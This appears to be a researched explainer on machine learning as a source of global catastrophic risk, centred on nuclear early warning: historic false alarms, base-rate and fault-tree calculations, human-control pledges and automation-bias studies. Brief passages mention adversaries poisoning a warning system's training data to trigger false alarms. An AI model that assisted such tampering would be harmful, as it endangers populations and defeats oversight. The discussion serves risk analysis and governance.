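# Machine learning and predictive systems as sources of global catastrophic and security risk

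## What are predictive and learning systems, and what counts as a global catastrophe?

A predictive system uses data to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a missile has left its silo or how poisonous an untested molecule is. Armed forces use these systems to interpret sensor data and pick out targets, chemists to design molecules, banks to trade, and media companies to choose which posts each reader sees first. Engineers build most of the newer systems with machine learning, fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand.

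Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or ruins people on a global scale. Researchers who study it ask whether predictive systems could help cause such an event, or a war between states that leads to one. Their question covers simple programs as well as hypothetical machines that outwit their makers. For example, a warning program of modest ability could matter a great deal if the officer who reads its output also has a say over nuclear weapons.

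### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a predictive system that sorts cases into classes. A simple one could detect missile launches. A satellite records a flash of infrared light, and software converts it into three numbers, called inputs, which measure the flash's brightness, its duration and how steadily its source moves, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a flash that measures 0.8 for brightness, 0.6 for duration and 0.9 for steadiness of movement scores 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.76. If the designers have set the threshold at 0.7, the system reports a launch.

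The system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning of an event that is not happening. A missed event is one that happens without a warning. In an invented example, the satellite records 1,000 flashes in a year, of which 10 are launches and 990 are fires, gas flares and the like. With the threshold at 0.7, the system catches 9 launches and raises 40 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false alarms to 4, but the system then catches only 6 launches. Lowering it to 0.5 catches all 10 launches but raises 200 false alarms. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the designers need better inputs or better weights, so that the scores of launches and fires lie further apart.

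The base rate, which is how often the event occurs before any warning is considered, matters as much as the quality of the classifier. Here it is 1 in 100. At a threshold of 0.7, the system correctly classifies about 950 of the 990 harmless flashes, or 96%, but 40 of its 49 alarms are false. Harmless flashes outnumber launches 99 to 1, so even a 4% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

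The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so data alone cannot determine it. Suppose the score were a well-calibrated probability *p*, so that flashes with a score of 0.3 turned out to be launches 30% of the time. Let *A* be the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed launch. Staying silent has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and raising the alarm has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*. The alarm is worth raising when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *M*). If a miss does ninety-nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the right threshold is 1%. A fire brigade can make this calculation without much trouble, but it is far harder when either error could kill millions of people.

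### From hand-set weights to agents

In the example, a person chose the weights. Hand-weighted models are old and still common, and their advantage is that anyone can read the weights and see why a flash scored 0.76. A learned model gets its weights from examples. Engineers collect past flashes whose causes they know, start from arbitrary weights, measure how far the scores are from the right answers, and run an algorithm that adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat the adjustment, often millions of times. A modern neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and can have billions of weights. No person chose these weights, and few of them mean anything to a human reader. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the resulting worry that analysts find it hard to anticipate how a complex, opaque learned system will fail.

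Distribution shift, a well-understood cause of failure, is a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it receives in use. A launch classifier trained on flashes over desert may make errors over forest in the fire season. A rival state may also build a missile with a cooler-burning engine, so that the link the classifier learned between brightness and launches no longer holds. The usual accuracy test doesn't detect this problem, because engineers run it on examples held back from the same dataset, and those examples have the same gaps as the training data. The problem is worse for the events that matter most here. Nuclear attacks on nuclear-armed states have never happened, so a system meant to recognise one must learn from simulations, tests and guesses.

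The launch classifier only returns an estimate, and someone has to act on it. Engineers first train a language model to make predictions too, in this case about text. They usually then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, so its output may be a plan or a working computer program. An agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, often using tools such as a web browser, and many agents have a language model at their core. Any of these systems can also serve as a decision-support system, which sorts information or proposes options while a person formally decides. People who work with such software tend to accept its output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. When many organisations depend on the same data, models or suppliers, their systems can all fail together, which is called correlated failure.

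The abilities of learned systems have changed quickly. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed applications including face recognition, translation, game-playing and recommendation engines. Language models now write working software as well as prose, and companies run them as agents on long tasks with little human help. Developers' tests have changed too. Chin (2025) reports in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies generally include assessments of dangerous capabilities, and that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, names three areas of shared concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. There would have been little point in testing a 2019 translation program for any of these, although testing for an ability does not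 prove that a model has it.

### How many deaths make a global catastrophe?

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early and influential collection, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) exclude a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars' worth of damage, such as a major earthquake. They count one that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, even if some region of the world escapes. They left the range in between vague and saw no need yet for a precise cut-off.

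That vagueness does little harm when the subject is an asteroid that would kill hundreds of millions, but it makes weapons harder to classify. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke point out that scenarios in their field may involve hundreds of thousands of deaths, or a few million, with no clear reason to expect more. They therefore chose a working threshold within the vague range of at least one million deaths, spread over several regions of the world, from one event or a chain of directly linked ones. The deaths may occur within minutes or over as long as several years. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey of the treaties and institutions that deal with such dangers, sets a much higher threshold. It requires a plausible loss of at least 10% of the world's population, which today means over 800 million people.

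The COVID-19 pandemic is a good test case, partly because its death toll depends on how deaths are counted. The World Health Organization's annual report, *World health statistics 2026* (2026), gives 7.0 million reported deaths from the disease for 2020 to 2023. It also estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from past trends. The larger figure includes deaths that countries failed to report as COVID-19 and deaths from indirect effects such as disrupted health care.

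| Definition | Threshold | At 7.0 million reported deaths | At 22.1 million excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of loss | Unclear on deaths alone | Qualifies |
| Maas and colleagues | 1 million deaths across several regions within several years | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Rhodes and Kemp | 10% of world population | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |

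Even the higher count is roughly 0.3% of humanity, so the pandemic would have had to be about thirty-five times as deadly to meet the 10% threshold. Neither world war killed a tenth of the world's population, though Bostrom and Cirkovic list both as past global catastrophes. The choice of threshold therefore matters for any claim about AI and war. A nuclear exchange that destroyed a dozen large cities on two continents could pass the two lower thresholds but fall well short of the third. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens either several million fatalities or severe disruption to the global social and political order. The second criterion could include a collapse of finance or communications that killed comparatively few people directly.

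Bostrom and Cirkovic count some dangers as risks even when their probability can't be rigorously estimated. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from craters and surveys of the sky. But Bostrom and Cirkovic argue that no rigorous scientific method gives the probability of a serious terrorist attack with a biological weapon in the next decade, so analysts have to rely largely on plausibility arguments, analogies and judgement. They include such cases because studying only what can be measured well would mean ignoring some of the largest dangers. They give the example of a cave that may be empty but is still unsafe for a person who doesn't know whether a lion lives there. Nearly every way a predictive system might contribute to a catastrophe is much more like these cases than like an asteroid strike.

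### Existential risks and risk factors

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a lasting worldwide tyranny. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. Their practical reason for singling these risks out is that people could not learn from one such disaster how to prevent another. They also say that how much worse such a disaster would be than a catastrophe with survivors depends on disputed questions of value, especially how much weight to give to people who might live in the future.

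In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished the sources of existential risk from risk factors. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) list nuclear weapons, pandemics, runaway climate change and unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) among his sources. A risk factor is a situation or event that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without being the catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which need not end humanity but could push the combatants to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of something worse. Even without such weapons, the war could kill tens of millions of people, which would make it a global catastrophe as well as a risk factor for an existential one.

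This matters for predictive systems because much of the case against them, including Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's causal map for AI already in use, treats them as risk factors. Anyone making this argument has to show both that the system worsens some condition and that the condition makes catastrophe more likely. Each claim needs its own evidence. Authors use the terms differently, though. Chin adopts a definition under which a risk source is anything that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination", which would also include most of Ord's risk factors.

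### Accident, misuse and structure

Risks can also be divided by how the harm comes about. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme, an accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse happens when a person uses a system unethically and usually maliciously, for instance by faking a voice to trick someone into giving up a password.

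Structural risk arises when a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. It can occur without a malfunction or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the European railways of 1914. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start and widen a war that many participants entered for defensive reasons. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, they contributed to the war while working as designed.

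Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell these cases apart by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might have prevented the car crash, and a criminal who feared punishment might not have used the fake voice. When the risk is structural, changing one person's behaviour barely changes the danger. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

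Real cases do not always fit neatly under one label. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) argues more generally that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. That seems right, but a category that includes nearly every risk is not much use for sorting them. The three labels are probably more useful as questions to ask about each case, because the answers point to different remedies: sturdier engineering, tighter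 control of access, or agreements that change everyone's incentives.

Chin also asks whether the harm comes from a system's failure or from its competence. A launch classifier that raises a false alarm is dangerous because it has failed, while a chemistry model that designs a working poison is dangerous because it has succeeded, and greater accuracy would make it more so.

### Deterrence and the routes to catastrophe

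Many of the proposed dangers involve nuclear weapons. Deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening to retaliate. The threat is believable only if enough weapons would survive the enemy's first strike, so nuclear states hide missiles in submarines and move others around on trucks. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that a state that doubts its second-strike capability has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive.

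Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to order or prevent the use of its nuclear weapons. It must always carry out a leader's valid order and never allow the weapons to be used without one. Meeting one of these demands more reliably tends to make the other harder to meet, much as reducing the classifier's missed launches increases its false alarms.

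Predictive systems could disturb these arrangements in several ways. A learned warning system might raise a false alarm, and the officer on duty might accept it out of automation bias. A language model might recommend escalation to officials in a crisis. A forecast that an enemy is about to attack could provoke the war its users hoped to avoid, and better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles could make a first strike tempting. Maas and colleagues consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons a likelier path to global catastrophe than swarms of autonomous drones. Beyond nuclear weapons, researchers worry that predictive models in biology and chemistry could enable more people to kill on a mass scale. They also worry that correlated failures could bring down markets, power grids or computer networks, and that everyday ranking and surveillance systems could leave societies less able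 to cope with other dangers. Some also argue that a system built only to predict could itself become dangerous.

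## Would machine learning make false nuclear alarms more or less likely?

Warning systems that ran on hand-written rules have already produced false alarms of nuclear attack. The best-known occurred in 1979 and 1980 at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, and in 1983 in a Soviet satellite system. These alarms had different causes, and machine learning would have helped with only some of them.

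### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The US system relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe this double check as a fundamental feature of the design. A fire may resemble a missile on a heat sensor, but radar would detect no missile. There was little time to check, however, because Soviet land-based missiles would have landed about 30 minutes after launch, and missiles from submarines could have arrived sooner.

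Officers at four command posts dealt with suspicious data in stages, starting with a missile display conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 the numbers were 2,159 and 69. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

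Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. Two began with real objects: a rocket body falling out of orbit, which a radar misidentified as a launch, and a submarine missile in a Soviet training exercise, which had an unusual range of projected impact points. The other two began in NORAD's own computers.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, includes an account by Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official who later headed the CIA. Gates says an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report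 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. By his account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

Software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live display. Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive considers that a distortion. A review board at NORAD (1980) spent four months testing and analysing the system, and the commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, had warned the Air Force of serious problems with NORAD's new computers, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system two months before the alarm.

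The 1980 alarms had a different cause. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes three of them within two weeks. The first lasted six seconds. In the second, early on 3 June, SAC's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, and within two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Ten minutes later the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. Pacific Command sent up its airborne command post, as its procedures required whenever a threat assessment conference met. The alert ended after about half an hour. Engineers installed a software fix, but it failed to catch the same error on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

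The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in a device that put NORAD's findings into messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly turned some zeros into 2s. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the filler, added a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, and told SAC's duty officer to compare its warnings with data straight from the sensors.

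According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers. Brown's memo adds that sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

The Soviet alarm of September 1983 was harder to dismiss because it came from the sensing system itself. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the system misread sunlight passing through clouds and reported five American intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and fairly untested. He judged the alarm false and did not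 report an attack.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues, according to the National Security Archive, that officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false data, or if the two countries had been in a serious political dispute. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from 1985, reports that false events were still occurring after the fixes.

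The 1979 and 1980 false alarms came from errors introduced after the sensor stage, so a better missile classifier would not have prevented either. A learned monitor for faulty equipment might have spotted the random 2s in 1980, but the officers on duty noticed them without one. The 1983 alarm was a classification error, and a system trained on more examples of sunlit clouds could have made a real difference.

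### Why most alarms would be false

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine. Let *b* be the base rate of attacks per day, *d* the share of attacks the system detects, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. Then:

P(attack, given an alarm) = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Nobody knows the true numbers, but suppose for illustration that a warning system detects 99% of attacks, raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and faces a real attack on 1 day in a million. Over a million days, there would be about one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms, so about 1% of alarms would be genuine. Now suppose that a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 per day. Over 10,000 such days, the system would detect about ten attacks and raise one false alarm, so about 91% of alarms would be genuine.

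An officer who dismisses alarms in a quiet year is usually right, but the same habit would be a serious mistake in a crisis, even though the equipment is identical. About one alarm in eleven is still false during a crisis, when leaders are most ready to believe it.

Petrov's reasoning fits the same rule. Suppose, again for illustration, that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The small number would then be 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. This lowers the crisis figure from 91% to about 17%.

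A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. On a quiet day, an alarm from both would be genuine about 99% of the time. If both sensors always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and the figure drops back to about 1%. Even if only 1 in 100 of each sensor's false alarms is shared with the other, the figure falls from 99% to about 49%.

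| Illustrative case | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|
| One sensor, quiet day | 1% |
| One sensor, quiet day, a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| One sensor, crisis | 91% |
| One sensor, crisis, ten times as many false alarms | 50% |
| Two sensors with independent errors, quiet day | 99% |
| Two sensors sharing 1 in 100 of their false alarms, quiet day | 49% |
| Two sensors sharing every error, quiet day | 1% |

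The November 1979 alarm shows how easily people can count the same evidence more than once. Three command posts saw the same attack on their screens because all three were looking at the same simulated data. The independent evidence came from the sensors, which correctly registered no attack.

These figures also limit what a better classifier can achieve. If machine learning cut false alarms to a tenth, an alarm on a quiet day would still be false nine times out of ten. Having far fewer scares would be worthwhile, but each one would need just as much scepticism.

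### What changes when the system learns

Engineers can train a warning system to recognise missile launches using thousands of real heat signatures and radar tracks, because states test missiles, armies fire them in regional wars, and rockets carry satellites into orbit. They have no real examples of nuclear attacks to train it on. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) makes the related point that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the understanding of politics and military circumstances needed to judge whether the launch is a threat.

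Engineers can fill the gap with simulated attacks. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) accept that warning systems would need such synthetic data. One of the 32 experts they interviewed urged great care in creating and validating it. A system trained on simulations also learns their designers' guesses about how an enemy would attack.

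Simulated attacks also distort the base rate. To teach a classifier to recognize a rare event, engineers often train it on many more examples than it would meet in use. Suppose half the training examples are attacks, and the classifier gives a new case a score of 99%. If the score is well calibrated for that mixture, the evidence is 99 times more likely in an attack than on an ordinary day. If attacks happen on 1 day in a million, the true probability of an attack is about 0.01%. Engineers can correct the score if they know the real base rate, but nobody knows it for nuclear attacks.

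A crisis would bring a severe distribution shift. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department by the research organisation CNA, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) point out that most of the available data come from peacetime competition, because crises and wars are rare and each is different. In a crisis, armies disperse their missiles, jam radars and attack communications. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a headquarters that loses contact with several sensors. The cause could be a technical fault or an attack, and a learned system that wrongly flagged it as an attack could push a leader towards escalation. If crisis conditions made false alarms ten times as frequent, the crisis figure in the table would fall from 91% to 50%, and the screen would not show the change.

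Hand-written software has the same weakness to some extent. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon, which its designers had evidently not allowed for. But engineers could find the omission in the written rules and correct it. With a learned system, they often have to infer the gap from its mistakes, and a warning system that makes few mistakes gives them little evidence.

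Testing cannot easily settle this question. To show with 95% confidence that a system raises false alarms on fewer than 1 day in a million, engineers would need to run it for about 3 million days, or roughly 8,200 years, without a false alarm. They can test far more cases using recorded flashes and simulated tracks, but those tests cover only what someone has recorded or thought to simulate.

An enemy may also try to deceive the system. Warning sensors have always been vulnerable to decoys and jamming, but machine learning makes the training data a target too. McDonnell and colleagues warn that an adversary could tamper with these data so that the system later malfunctions. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues in a 2025 paper that machine-learning systems are particularly susceptible to attacks on their integrity, which could lead to critical errors in assessing threats.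 That paper is mainly about non-nuclear military systems, but the weakness doesn't depend on the type of weapon. A third party trying to start a war between two others would want a false alarm, although a state planning its own attack would want the warning system to miss it.

Finally, a neural network can be wrong while giving a very high score to something unlike anything in its training data, and Messmer warns that operators may have too little time or information to challenge an opaque system's mistake. Failures in older systems could also be hard to explain. Nobody reproduced the 1979 failure, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests. But the errors of 1980 were easy to see, because the numbers were absurd and varied from post to post. A learned system that merged every source into one plausible picture could remove the contradictions that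 alerted the officers. If the display still shows each sensor's readings next to the merged assessment, as NORAD's boards did in 1980, officers can notice that the radars have detected nothing.

### The case for better fusion

Those who favour AI in early warning mostly want to use it for sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one assessment. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the MIT nuclear strategist Austin Long argues that AI could speed up the assessment of a possible attack by combining sensor data with records of past launches. US processing of infrared and radar warning data is already highly automated, so Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with the risk from the existing semi-automated assessment.

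That is the right comparison, since the alternative to a learned system is an older computer system with its own record of false alarms. But Long doesn't quantify either risk, and his argument is strongest for detecting launches, where historical data exist. He also suggests adding intelligence on an enemy's nuclear readiness and submarine patrols. This could help distinguish a test from an attack, but the system would have the least data to learn from in this area.

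Many of the experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues expected more sensors and better data fusion to make warnings more reliable and reduce false ones. The NTI study also proposes a "multi-model rule", under which several AI models would vote on a warning so that one model's bias or fabrication could not raise the alarm alone. As with the two sensors, voting gives less protection when the models share sources of error. Models trained on the same simulations would inherit the same mistaken guesses, and models using data from one satellite could all misread the same sunlit cloud. Models that draw on physically different sensors would provide a much better check.

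Fusion might also give leaders more time. According to McDonnell and colleagues, a US, Russian or Chinese leader facing a land-based missile attack would have roughly 30 minutes before warheads began to detonate, and forces need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order. That leaves 15 to 25 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, consult advisers and choose a response. Earlier detection would allow a longer assessment, and faster transmission of orders would allow a later decision. Faster processing of intelligence gathered before any launch could save even more time. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, at least 36 hours passed after a flight photographed Soviet forces on the island before senior officials heard about it.

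Leaders might not use the extra minutes to think. McDonnell and colleagues also describe the opposite outcome, in which the United States, Russia and China all use AI to act faster and leave one another less time. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought that slowness could help to calm a crisis, because diplomatic messages take time to travel. A warning issued after one minute of tracking leaves more time than one issued after five, but it rests on less evidence, so the extra minutes are valuable only if officers use some of them to check it.

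The defence analyst Jaganath Sankaran, whom McDonnell and colleagues cite, makes a more cautious suggestion, which is to use AI to look for reasons to doubt a launch warning when people are overwhelmed by fear of an attack. The system would check whether clouds, faulty chips or stray test data had caused the warning. Its mistakes would mostly make people slower to recognise a real attack. That is also a terrible error, but a less damaging one for a state whose submarines could still retaliate.

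*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) gives a checklist for lower-risk uses of AI. A mistake should do little harm, and people should have enough time to check the output. Engineers should be able to judge the system against clear standards, cut it off from other systems when it goes wrong, and limit the damage. It also counts in a use's favour if private companies are already investing in the technology. Software that rules out false missile tracks meets several of these conditions, provided the original data stay visible. A system that declares an attack under way has enormous consequences, leaves only minutes for review, and cannot be evaluated against real cases because there are none.

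Machine learning would most likely make false alarms rarer in ordinary conditions, because its training data come from those conditions. Its effect is much less certain in a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous. Fewer peacetime alarms could even make matters worse if officers came to trust the system more (automation bias) and got less practice at doubting it. In 1980, Brown had the opposite worry, that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

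### Putting a number on the danger

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled the danger with a fault tree, an engineering method that works back from a disaster through the combinations of events that could cause it. Their model combines the rate of false alarms, the probability of a US–Russian crisis, and the probability that leaders would launch missiles in response to a false alarm.

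A much simplified example with invented numbers illustrates how such an estimate works. Suppose there are 2.5 serious false alarms a year, roughly the rate of threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and the two countries are in crisis 4% of the time. Suppose also that during a crisis, leaders would mistake 1 in 100 of these alarms for an attack and launch. Multiplying the three numbers gives a 1 in 1,000 risk per year of a launch caused by a false alarm. If leaders would make that mistake 1 time in 10, the risk is 1 in 100, and if 1 time in 10,000, it is 1 in 100,000.

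The historical record does little to narrow that last input. Four threat assessment conferences ended without a launch. If we treat them as equally dangerous trials and use no other evidence, we can't rule out a failure rate as high as 53% per conference at the usual 95% confidence level. Hardly anyone believes the rate was close to that high, but they base this on what they know about the officers and their procedures, not on the count. Any model of this kind therefore depends heavily on judgement.

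The inputs may also be related, because a crisis makes an alarm more believable and may make alarms more frequent. Multiplying their averages can then understate the risk. Alarm counts from around 1980 describe equipment that the United States has since replaced, and the public knows less about Soviet and Russian alarms than about American ones. Outsiders therefore have reason to be wary of using any such estimate as a forecast for today.

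The fault tree is more useful for showing where machine learning would act. Machine learning could reduce the number of alarms while raising the chance that leaders believe one. If a new system halved the false alarms but made each one four times as likely to convince a president, the total risk would double. The system would still look like an improvement if its developer reported only the false-alarm rate. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting recommended testing the people and the software together, in realistic settings, for false alarms, manipulation and declining performance as conditions change.

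### What is in use in 2026

Computers have helped the United States watch for nuclear attack since the late 1950s, when the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment began combining radar tracks of approaching bombers. Publicly known work on machine learning is more recent and mostly concerns sorting data. According to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude, and so reduce false tracks. She also reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, announced plans in 2026 for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss. Neither project is a machine learning system that declares a nuclear attack.

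Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" for now at the Pentagon, which is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, including the use of AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* predicts that AI will enter nuclear command systems over the next decade. It also says that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of these systems, and that many other military networks and sensors feed into them or could. A machine learning tool in one of those networks or sensors could therefore influence a nuclear warning even if nobody had installed it in the warning system itself.

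Less is known about other countries. McDonnell and colleagues found that Russia's armed forces were developing AI for early warning, partly because they feared that better American weapons would threaten their ability to retaliate. The team found very little in authoritative Chinese sources about China's plans for AI in its own nuclear operations.

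## Does keeping a person in charge remove the danger?

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point.

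Other nuclear states have taken similar positions. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the United States, China, Britain and France are among the states that have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

### What the pledge leaves open

A readout is a government's summary of a meeting, not a treaty, and this one neither defines human control nor provides a way to check that anyone is exercising it. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), states' positions and the terms they use are still unclear. Governments could use "human control" to describe a system with a human in the loop, which usually means it cannot act until a person approves, or one with a human on the loop, which usually means it acts unless a person stops it.

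A president could also technically keep the pledge while depending on software for his options and nearly everything he knew. Suppose one program reports a missile launch, a second estimates that a full attack has probably begun, and a third drafts two options for retaliation, each with a target list. The president then has ten minutes to choose.

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, and that it could affect how leaders interpret a warning or an enemy's intentions. If leaders rely on AI's assessments, or if AI speeds events up so much that they need it to keep pace, she thinks it is unclear what meaningful human control would consist of.

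Let *e* be the share of cases in which the software gives wrong advice, and *a* the chance that the person accepts wrong advice. The share of cases in which a mistake gets through is then *e* × *a*. A person who catches every mistake has an *a* of 0, while one who approves everything has an *a* of 1 and adds no safety. The pledge guarantees that a person will be present, but *a* could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person can also introduce errors, since people sometimes reject advice that was right.

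### How often people accept wrong advice

Researchers try to estimate *a* with experiments on automation bias. Many earlier experiments used small American samples or studied only pilots. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the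 advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

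These figures don't directly measure automation bias, because changing an answer after good advice is sensible. The control group also had no opportunity to switch, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answers on a second look without advice.

A newer experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, the comparison group followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%.

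Those percentages understate the problem because the denominator also includes rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI estimates *a* at 18.2% for the young civilians and 8.3% for the cadets.

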